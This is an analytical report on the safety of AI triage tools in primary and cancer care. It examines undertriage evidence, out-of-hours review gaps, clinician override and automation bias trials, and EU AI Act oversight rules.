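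This is prior approval, and its weakness is that requests wait in a queue until someone reviews them. Staff in the same study argued that if demand went unchecked, urgent problems and vulnerable patients would get lost among the other requests.

Some newer systems combine fixed rules with machine learning. They analyse the request, the patient's record and the practice's free capacity, then suggest an urgency level and a route. Shaw and colleagues write that people still make the final decision and that fully automated triage is not yet widespread in the NHS. Their document is the plan for an evaluation due to finish by the end of January 2027.

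Rapid Health's Smart Triage can already book appointments itself. According to the NHS Innovation Accelerator, which supports new products in the health service, patients give their symptoms online, by phone or in person. The software asks structured questions about urgency, needs and preferences, then assigns each patient to care without any action by staff. If the practice has enabled booking, patients can choose from the available appointments.

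Suppose the software rates the woman as non-urgent and she picks Thursday. The practice can control how much capacity the system has to offer, but it does not set the urgency rules. Rapid Health (2026) states in its service description for public-sector buyers that it maintains the clinical logic centrally and that buyers do not modify it. Central control stops a crowded practice from quietly raising the threshold for an urgent appointment, the kind of downgrade the Emergency Nurses Association warns against. But a GP who keeps finding patients with chest pressure booked too late can only move each patient and ask the company to change the rule.

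Once the woman has her booking, staff can only reverse it. If nobody checks the new bookings before Thursday, the first person who could do so is the clinician she is booked to see.

Rapid Health presents the lack of staff involvement as an advantage. Its *Better manage patient demand with smarter triage in primary care* says that most competing systems pass requests to staff, so practices typically switch them off before closing time, when they could no longer handle the demand safely. The company told Digital Health News that most of its customers leave Smart Triage on 24 hours a day, so their patients have access to a GP at any hour. At night, patients have access to software that can book a GP appointment. If the software assigns the wrong urgency at 11 p.m., nobody is working at the practice to notice before morning.

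### The evaluation of Smart Triage

Unity Insights, an evaluation company, studied Smart Triage at The Groves Medical Centre in New Malden between October 2023 and February 2024. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional body that helps the NHS adopt new products, funded the study. The average wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three, according to Health Tech World's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in waiting times with autonomous AI triage*. Griffiths (2024), in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*, adds that the practice delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone, that same-day appointments fell by 69%, and that the system allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement.

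These figures compare one practice with itself over a few months, so other changes there may have contributed. The fall in same-day appointments is also hard to interpret. Many patients probably ask to be seen today only because they would otherwise wait 11 days, and would accept an appointment in three days. Turning unused same-day slots into pre-bookable ones would then shorten the wait by itself. But same-day appointments would also fall if the system undertriaged patients. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators would have to follow the patients who no longer got a same-day appointment and count how many ended up in an emergency department.

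The 91% figure does not measure how often staff overrode the system. The other 9% could include patients whom the software passed to staff by design, patients whom a receptionist booked, and patients whose urgency a clinician changed. Staff might also have moved some of the 91% later. No published figures appear to show how often staff changed Smart Triage's decisions, whether the changes raised or lowered urgency, or whether any patient came to harm.

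Hatim Abdulhussein, a practising GP who heads the body that funded the evaluation, praises the product in Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App*. His endorsement is no reason to doubt the waiting times, but a safety evaluation would be more convincing if its funder were not responsible for spreading new technology.

Researchers and companies have paid more attention to what patients and staff think. Digital Health News reports that 69% of patients at Manor Court Surgery, another practice with Rapid Health's software, preferred automated triage. Healthwatch Kent's *The Digital Front Door Project* (2024) drew on conversations with 209 members of the public and 27 staff about Anima, a different online system used in Tunbridge Wells. During the project, Anima overtook the telephone as the most common way to book.

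Alamoudi and colleagues, in their article on the types of triage system, describe research at 14 UK practices in which 16 staff and 24 patients considered possible uses of AI, including automatic booking. Their acceptance of these uses depended on clinical oversight, timely responses and continuing evaluation. A practice that relies on automatic booking can provide clinical oversight only if a clinician regularly reads the bookings.

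The team behind PATCHS, another triage system for general practice, checked its safety and acceptability before clinical use, partly by examining its triage performance, according to NIHR ARC Greater Manchester's *Patient Automated Triage and Clinical Hub Scheduling system (PATCHS)*. Testing before launch can find bad recommendations, but it cannot show how long it would take someone in a busy practice to correct them.

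### Four studies of rule-based tools

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (October 2026), Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues searched more than a decade of research, up to November 2025, for studies that had followed real primary care patients forward in time. They found four, all of which tested tools built from fixed rules or decision trees. No study of a machine-learning system or a language model qualified, and none of the four took place in the UK.

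| Country and tool | What counted as undertriage | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Omaolo symptom checker | Any urgency below the nurse's | 151 of 877 (17.2%) |
| United States, COVID-19 self-triage tool | No emergency advice for a patient who went to an emergency department within 48 hours | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Netherlands, "Should I see a doctor?" app | Advice not to call a doctor when the telephone nurse advised calling | 14 of 126 (11%) |
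| Canada, prototype symptom checker | A missed urgent case with potential for harm | 9 of 581 (2%) |

Much of the gap between the Finnish and Canadian figures comes from these definitions. Only 21 of the 151 undertriaged Finnish patients had a problem that the nurse rated urgent and the tool did not. If only those 21 are counted, the Finnish rate is 2.4%, close to the Canadian one. The same distinction explains why the Finnish study reported both 17.2% undertriage and 97.6% "safe" triage for the same patients.

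The American study's reference standard is weak because its researchers checked the tool's advice against what patients did next. If the tool wrongly told someone to stay at home and the patient did so, they counted the advice as correct. In Canada, the tool recognised all ten emergencies in the study, but by the calculation used for the AMIE study, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%. The Dutch researchers recruited 4,456 app users but compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.

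None of the four studies assessed adverse events, so the lack of reported harm is only weak evidence of safety. The Finnish researchers reviewed their 21 most worrying cases and found that safety was not compromised in any of them, but a nurse had assessed all of those patients, so none of them relied on the tool's advice alone. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated that 90.8% of triage decisions were safe, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. They describe this estimate as a starting point for further research, and the interval is too wide to help a practice decide whether to buy a tool.

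No study compared safety between social groups, although two had collected enough information to do so. The Finnish study recorded no patient characteristics. Shaw and colleagues describe how language barriers, disability and unstable internet access can keep people from using online triage, and how some forms time out before a patient has finished. Suppose a tool undertriages 15% of patients with limited English, who make up a tenth of its users, and 4% of everyone else. The overall rate would be about 5%, and the difference would be visible only in separate figures for each group.

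### Duke's voice agent

Cancer services have a similar problem sorting phone calls. Patients use the same lines to change an appointment and to report side effects, and during chemotherapy even a slight fever can signal a life-threatening infection.

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending Sage, an AI voice agent from Ellipsis Health, to all eight of its locations, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 3 December 2026). Sage collects intake information and filters out non-clinical requests. In a pilot, it cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) gives the figures as 75% before and 26% after. Sage is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year.

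Of every 1,000 calls, about 490 that would once have gone straight to a nurse now go somewhere else first. This does no harm to patients who only want to change an appointment, and it gives nurses more time for sicker patients. But a caller may ask about an appointment and mention a fever in passing. If the agent missed a dangerous symptom in one of every 100 diverted calls, about five of every 1,000 callers would be at risk, and the headline result would not change.

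A nurse may still deal with many of the diverted calls after the agent has taken the details. The agent has then delayed the nurse's check, and how much this matters depends on the length of the delay. A nurse who hears about a fever two minutes later can still act in good time, but one who finds it in a list of messages at the end of the afternoon may be too late to prevent serious illness.

Duke does not appear to have published the agent's rules for passing a caller to a nurse, how often it has failed to do so, or how quickly nurses respond. Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* describes how Duke vets AI tools in general. Staff ask whether a tool reduces workload without introducing errors, test it on local patient data and in Duke's clinics, and drop it if the risks outweigh the benefits. Duke may therefore have measured the agent's errors during the pilot, but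 other hospitals considering the same product cannot learn from the results.

The manufacturer's executives told Fierce Healthcare, in *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*, that Sage is emotionally intelligent and adjusts its tone to the patient's state. A warm manner may help intake by encouraging a frightened patient to say more, but it does not show that the software recognises an emergency. Yesil rightly warns that a fall in calls does not show this either.

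Duke's agent also depends on patients to call. Targeted Oncology (2026) describes a cancer programme that contacts its patients three times a week, twice to check on symptoms and once with a broader questionnaire, and passes problems to a nurse or an advanced practitioner. Regular contact can pick up symptoms that patients would not have thought worth a call, but it helps only if someone acts on their answers.

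### Red alerts in Leicester

A hospital service in Leicester measured how quickly staff acted on such answers. Mohamed Azhar, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review*, tested an app called OncsCare for ten weeks in summer 2025. The 32 participants were receiving cancer drugs and kept full access to their usual care. Each day they answered questions about their temperature and symptoms such as breathlessness, diarrhoea and pain. The app used fixed rules, based on a national nursing guideline, to turn the answers into one of three results:

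- Green reassured the patient, and no clinician had to review it.
- Amber told the patient to monitor the symptoms and wait for a review, which staff carried out in two batches a day.
- Red told the patient to call the hospital's cancer helpline urgently, or to go to the emergency department if unwell. It also alerted staff on a dashboard at once.

The patients completed 1,444 daily check-ins, which produced 228 amber and 134 red alerts. To avoid reviewing the same problem repeatedly, the service grouped alerts about similar symptoms within 48 hours of each other, which reduced the 362 alerts to 62 episodes. The clinician decided that 38 episodes needed no action. The other 24 led to telephone advice, a hospital assessment or, in one case, direct admission.

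Clinicians therefore declined to escalate most of what the app flagged. Staff who see many harmless alerts may start to pay less attention to them, although the three clinicians interviewed reported no extra workload. Some alerts were worth reading, as six hospital admissions followed a review, including one for a blood clot in the lung and two for febrile neutropenia, a fever in a patient with too few white blood cells to fight infection.

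Staff watched the dashboard from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, and 69 of the red alerts arrived in those hours. The median time to a clinician's first response was 47 minutes, with a range of 12 minutes to six hours. Three reviews took more than two hours because staff were busy in the assessment unit. Mohamed Azhar and colleagues report that these patients got help through the helpline and came to no harm.

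The six-hour maximum wait in these results is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that staff reviewed 66 of the 69 alerts on the same day. If the other three waited until the next working day, they waited at least 16 hours. The researchers may have excluded overnight hours, or "same day" may have had some narrower meaning.

### Outside working hours

The other 65 red alerts, almost half the total, arrived when nobody was watching the dashboard. Those patients had the instruction on their screens and could call a helpline that nurses staffed day and night. The evaluation does not report how many of them called, or how soon they spoke to a clinician. Mohamed Azhar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the app changed what patients did out of hours.

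The 47-minute median therefore describes only about half of the red alerts. If all the out-of-hours alerts had waited longer for review than the daytime ones, the median for the whole group would have been more than two hours. An alert sent just after 5 p.m. on a Friday would have stayed on the dashboard for 64 hours before staff returned. Patients who followed the instruction to call the helpline presumably got help much sooner, but they had to make the call themselves. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants often failed to use correct information from a chatbot.

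At a weekend, an amber result that should have been red could be more dangerous than a red one. A patient who gets the red message is sent to people who are on duty, but one who gets the amber message has to wait for a review. Staff watched the dashboard only on weekdays, so a patient who received an amber message on Friday evening might have waited until Monday. During the week, a clinician could have corrected the same mistake within hours. The evaluation divides only red alerts by time of day, so it does not show how many amber alerts were sent when nobody was watching the dashboard.

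Staff had even less opportunity to correct a green result. Two patients received a green result in the morning and went to hospital later that day, one with severe abdominal pain and the other with febrile neutropenia. The researchers concluded that both problems had begun after the check-in, so the app had not wrongly reassured anyone. Both patients sought care on their own initiative. With one check-in a day and no review of green results, hospital staff would not have known they were getting worse.

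The researchers compared the app's records with every participant's hospital visits and found no harm that they could attribute to it. With only 32 patients, that result is compatible with harm to as many as 9% of similar patients. The lead author developed OncsCare. Independent reviewers checked about a fifth of the episodes, and in 84.6% of those they agreed with the original judgement on whether action was needed. Participants had to have access to a smartphone or tablet and be able to give consent in English, so the results may not apply to patients who would struggle with the app.

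In *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits*, Caffrey (2026) describes a US company selling a similar service that combines AI-supported triage with cancer nurses. The company divides the work into capturing, understanding, prioritising and acting on a symptom, then documenting the result. It argues that patients benefit less when a service leaves out some of these steps. The company has an interest in selling nursing care along with the software, but the Leicester figures support its argument. OncsCare could capture and prioritise a symptom at any hour, while the staff assigned to act on its alerts worked 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

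Leicester already had helpline nurses on duty at night. If the red alerts had also gone to them, a nurse could have phoned the patient without waiting for a call, though the helpline might have needed more staff. A general practice that leaves automatic booking on overnight usually has no nurse to alert. If the woman with chest pressure sends her request at 11 p.m. and the software offers her an appointment on Thursday, nobody at the practice can override that decision until the next morning, and then only if someone checks the night's bookings first thing.

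## Whether clinicians override the right cases

A nurse who checks the night's bookings in the morning still has to change the right ones. The nurse may follow wrong advice by leaving a patient with chest pressure booked for Thursday because the software chose that day. The nurse may also reject right advice if the software marks the same request as urgent, moving the patient to Thursday after reading that the patient suspects indigestion. Automation bias explains only the first mistake, and telling staff to distrust the software could make the second more common.

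### When overrides make a service less safe

Suppose 200 people with emergencies contact a service in a year. The software rates 180 of them as urgent and misses 20. Staff spot 12 of the 20 in time and raise their urgency, but they also wrongly downgrade nine of the 180. The service then misses 20 − 12 + 9 = 17 emergencies, so the 21 overrides prevented three misses overall.

The general formula needs three quantities:

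- *m*, the share of emergencies that the software misses (here 20 of 200, or 10%)
- *r*, the share of those misses that staff rescue (12 of 20, or 60%)
- *d*, the share of correctly flagged emergencies that staff downgrade (9 of 180, or 5%)

The share of emergencies still missed after overrides is *m*(1 − *r*) + *d*(1 − *m*). In the example, this is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.085, or 17 of 200 emergencies.

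Overrides reduce the number of missed emergencies only if staff rescue more patients than they wrongly downgrade, that is, if *rm* is greater than *d*(1 − *m*). With 12 wrong downgrades instead of nine, overrides would not change the number of missed emergencies, and with 13 they would increase it.

The same condition can be written as *m* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). For staff who rescue 60% and downgrade 5%, the break-even point is a software miss rate of 7.7%. If the software misses fewer emergencies than that, the same staff make the service less safe:

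| Missed by the software, of 200 | Rescued by staff | Wrongly downgraded | Still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| 10 | 6 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

Staff judge equally well in every row. In the last row, they have only four misses to correct and 196 correct decisions they could wrongly override, so their overrides nearly triple the number of misses. Patients are still better off with the more accurate software, since the service misses 11.4 emergencies with it and 24 with the less accurate software.

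In practice the two rates would probably change when the software changes. Staff who learn that the software is usually right may downgrade fewer patients, but they may also stop looking for its mistakes, and the few emergencies it still misses may be the hardest to recognise. A service therefore has to measure *r* and *d* again after a major update. It can't work them out from a total override rate like the one for TriageGO.

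The formula leaves out patients without emergencies. Staff could rescue all 20 missed patients by marking everyone urgent, so the 12 rescues are worth less if they came with 600 needless upgrades than if they came with 30. The formula also counts every missed emergency equally, although a few hours' delay does more harm in some illnesses than others.

### Disagreements in virtual urgent care

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic run with the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai, patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat with an AI system from K Health. The system uses the answers and the patient's health record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do.

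*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI's suggestions with the physicians' decisions in 461 visits from June and July 2024. The two matched on every point in 262 visits and differed in the other 199. Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and 85 randomly chosen matching visits. They rated both sets of recommendations on a four-point scale from "optimal" to "potentially harmful".

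After weighting the results to represent all 461 visits, the researchers found that the AI had the better rating in 20.8% of them and the physician in 11.3%. The ratings were equal in the remaining 67.9%.

The "potentially harmful" ratings matter most for safety because they covered mistakes such as not sending an apparently urgent patient to the emergency department. Reviewers gave this rating to the AI in about 13 visits and to the physicians in about 21, including eight visits where both received it. Physicians therefore avoided about five of the AI's potentially harmful recommendations, but made potentially harmful decisions in about 13 visits where the AI had not. With numbers this small, the difference between 13 and 21 could be due to chance.

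Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and nobody recorded whether they did, so some of these disagreements may not have been overrides. The study therefore suggests that these physicians might have done better by consulting the AI more, but it doesn't measure how well they judged its advice.

The reviewers' reasons help in deciding when to trust the AI and when to trust the physician. They cover 111 disagreements in which the ratings differed and at least one side did poorly. In 15.2% of these, the AI did better because the physician had failed to refer the patient for in-person care. In 5.9%, the physician made such a referral and the AI did not. Physicians also did better by avoiding needless emergency referrals (8.0%) and by noticing that the patient's story had changed since the chat (6.2%), for example with contradictory answers about breathlessness. Clinicians have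 particularly good reason to override a recommendation when they have learned something new since the software made it.

K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped review the cases. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third reviewer because the first two had given quite different scores. Nobody followed the patients to see which recommendations had been right.

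The comparison also leaves out 133 visits in which the AI withheld its recommendations. The AI does this when it estimates an intermediate probability that the patient needs an emergency department, and it then suggests only that the physician consider sending the patient there. These borderline patients are the hardest to triage, and the study does not show whether the AI or the physicians would have judged them better.

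### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An older trial from Denmark shows that correct advice may do little to change what people do. From September 2018 to December 2019, a machine-learning model analyzed calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a threshold, a program randomly selected whether the dispatcher would see an alert. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could act on the alert or ignore it.

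Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, analysed 654 calls in which the model flagged a cardiac arrest and a national registry confirmed it. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups, although the alert appeared some 20 seconds earlier.

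In 22 calls, a dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest. The researchers conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and wish they had trained the dispatchers more. But 82.2% of the alerts in that group were false, so a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full cardiac-arrest responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A service might well accept the extra responses, since they would increase urgent ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%.

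The trial does not rule out a modest benefit from alerts. The researchers chose its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better with alerts. No later trial had resolved the question by December 2024, when the review *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024) found only one randomised trial on the subject, which had tested such alerts.

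The main analysis included only correct alerts, so it tested whether dispatchers rejected correct advice. It could not show how often false alerts misled them, or whether they became less watchful when no alert appeared.

### Physicians shown wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested the opposite failure, in which physicians follow wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

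| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, correct first-choice diagnoses in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. The training course evidently did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

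In an American experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems, based on real cases. When the AI's prediction about a condition was wrong, clinicians who saw it chose correctly 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. Those who saw the wrong prediction chose more needless treatments (55% against 40%) and missed more necessary ones (41% against 31%).

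Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Clinicians could develop the same trust in new software that performs well in its first weeks.

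*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. But the Pakistani and American experiments used clinicians and clinical cases, so a lack of expertise can't explain their results. Participants may have cared less because no real patient was waiting, though clinicians treating real patients have less time to think.

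Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it should be in a working service. A nurse who sees one serious error in a hundred cases has less practice at spotting errors than a physician who sees three in six, and has more reason to expect the next recommendation to be right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. This is further evidence against asking staff to give reasons only for overrides, although having to give a reason might also prevent some wrong downgrades.

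### Explanations

An explanation should help a clinician only if it makes wrong advice less convincing than right advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from images and short descriptions. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, counting only the top item for the list. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation was correct.

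| Form of the advice | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81.2% to 90.1% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| List of five | 75.0% to 87.7% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% to 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors recognise flawed advice. Radiologists did reject wrong advice more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but only about as often as with the single diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation. These results rest on only four to seven cases of wrong advice per format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis seems to come from radiologists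 following correct advice more often and from the model being right more often (80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not).

The poor results for the list matter for intake tools because PreA and AMIE both present several possible diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. PreA's list is shorter and includes evidence against each diagnosis, which may reduce the problem.

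A clinician who rejects a wrong answer can still choose another wrong one. Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong single diagnoses, yet the model alone scored higher than any group of radiologists, so many of them must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. A nurse can't make this mistake when the only options are "urgent" and "not urgent", but on a five-level scale the nurse can raise a patient from level 4 to level 3 when the right level was 2.

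Explanations that highlight parts of an image have done little to prevent errors. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team, 457 clinicians had a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations had shown clinicians that the model was relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

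### Confidence displays and withheld advice

A display that separates doubtful recommendations from sound ones could help clinicians decide which to check most closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers deliberately put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

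Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because half of the advice was wrong and the physicians could choose whether to use it. But the researchers had planted the errors, and three independent models may detect a planted error more easily than one a model makes on its own. If all the models fail to connect "indigestion" with the heart, the display will show a green light. Basing the score on the system's own confidence may work no better, because AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

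A stricter version hides doubtful advice. In the American experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave 134 of the clinicians a system that replaced its wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". For the conditions the model got wrong, these clinicians were 55% accurate, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for those without AI. Hiding the predictions brought needless treatments back to about the level without AI (41% against 40%), but clinicians still missed 42% of necessary treatments, compared with 31% without AI.

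Every participant in that group had confirmed that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient lacked the condition. Some may still have read it that way, or given more weight to the conditions for which the system showed a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support software and by two points among those who had, though these groups also differed in age and profession.

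The experiment favored the remedy because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, which no real system can do. In triage, a nurse might take a missing urgency level as a sign that nothing is wrong. The Cedars-Sinai system partly guards against this by suggesting an emergency referral when it withholds everything else, but nobody has compared that message with a blank.

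### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Software can't influence a judgement that a clinician commits to before seeing its output. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

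Physicians scored 75% before getting help from the AI. Those who answered first reached 82% after revising, and those who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This is evidence against making clinicians decide first, but the AI alone scored 87%, so participants mostly saw good advice, and being influenced early by good advice helps. Unlike the Pakistani trials, this trial did not insert errors, so it can't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

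Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's analysis showed how each of them used it. After seeing it, they improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. TriageGO's agreement rate and the doctors' notes in the PreA trial could not show these changes.

The order also influenced the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Although the AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answer, in a sample of these cases its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A service that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the software produce its recommendation before it receives the clinician's.

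Clinicians took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI and 631 seconds when the AI answered first. The difference could be due to chance. These were long diagnostic cases, and a nurse should need much less time to choose one of five triage levels before seeing the software's choice, but no trial here tested this with triage nurses or with a queue of patients waiting.

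## What the law requires of override and records

European Union law will soon require that staff be able to override high-risk triage software, regardless of how well they do it. US federal law has no such general rule, and England relies mainly on clinical safety standards and data protection law. None of the three sets a deadline for staff to review the software's decisions or a minimum number of reviewers on duty.

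### When triage software is high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, apply only to "high-risk" systems. Triage software can be high-risk because it is a medical device or because the Act lists its use as high-risk.

The medical device route, in Article 6(1), applies if an independent body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that EU device law requires this assessment for everything except the simplest class of device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually belongs to a higher class, so most software that rates the urgency of symptoms will probably be high-risk under this route.

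Annex III of the Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a program that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. They also classify a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service as high-risk, but not software that only schedules medical appointments.

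If a system rates a patient's urgency and then books the appointment, the Commission would assess the two functions together if they jointly influence the decision about the patient. A supplier therefore could not avoid the list by selling the booking function as a separate module. It is less clear whether the list covers a general practice, which is not an emergency service. For most practices, the medical device route matters more.

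Putting a nurse in charge of the final decision does not change the system's high-risk classification. The Commission reasons that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight can't exempt a system from the category. The Act does exempt some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and estimating a patient's health risk from personal data probably counts as profiling. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the May 2026 text was a draft for consultation.

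### Dates and exceptions

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not apply to anyone. They were due to apply in August 2026 to listed systems and in August 2027 to products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

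Emergency triage software that is also a medical device could fall under either date. Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's draft as applying both routes at once, but one passage of the draft suggests that the list matters only when the device route does not apply. Under the amended Act, such a system follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the Act does not settle which date applies. A cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date.

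Many systems already in use may remain exempt for longer. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules take effect for it, they apply only after a significant change in its design. The same exemption covers further copies of the same model that the supplier sells later. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a private clinic could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely. Replacing the underlying language model, as Google did halfway through the AMIE study, might count as a significant change, but the amending regulation gives no test for this.

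The Act could still stop applying directly to medical devices. Council and Parliament rejected this change in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, and the July regulation made it only for machinery. In a July position paper, the German Medical Association (2026) opposed the same change in a separate proposal to reform device law. It wanted the change deleted or, failing that, the high-risk requirements and the duties of users copied into the device rules. If the change passed without such copying, Article 14 would no longer apply directly to most of the software described here.

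### What Article 14 requires people to be able to do

Article 14 is addressed to the manufacturer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provisions that matter most for override. An overseer must be able to:

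- decide not to use the system in a particular situation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

A nurse would have to be able to cancel the Thursday appointment for the woman with chest pressure and send her to hospital. The safe state for a booking system at 11 p.m. is less obvious, because if the system goes blank, the next patient with chest pain gets no advice.

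SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out the clinic's own duties. As a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It remains free to organise its own resources. The clinic therefore has to give a capable nurse the power to change bookings, but the article does not specify how many nurses are needed, how many bookings each may check or how soon.

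For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. It sets no such minimum for triage.

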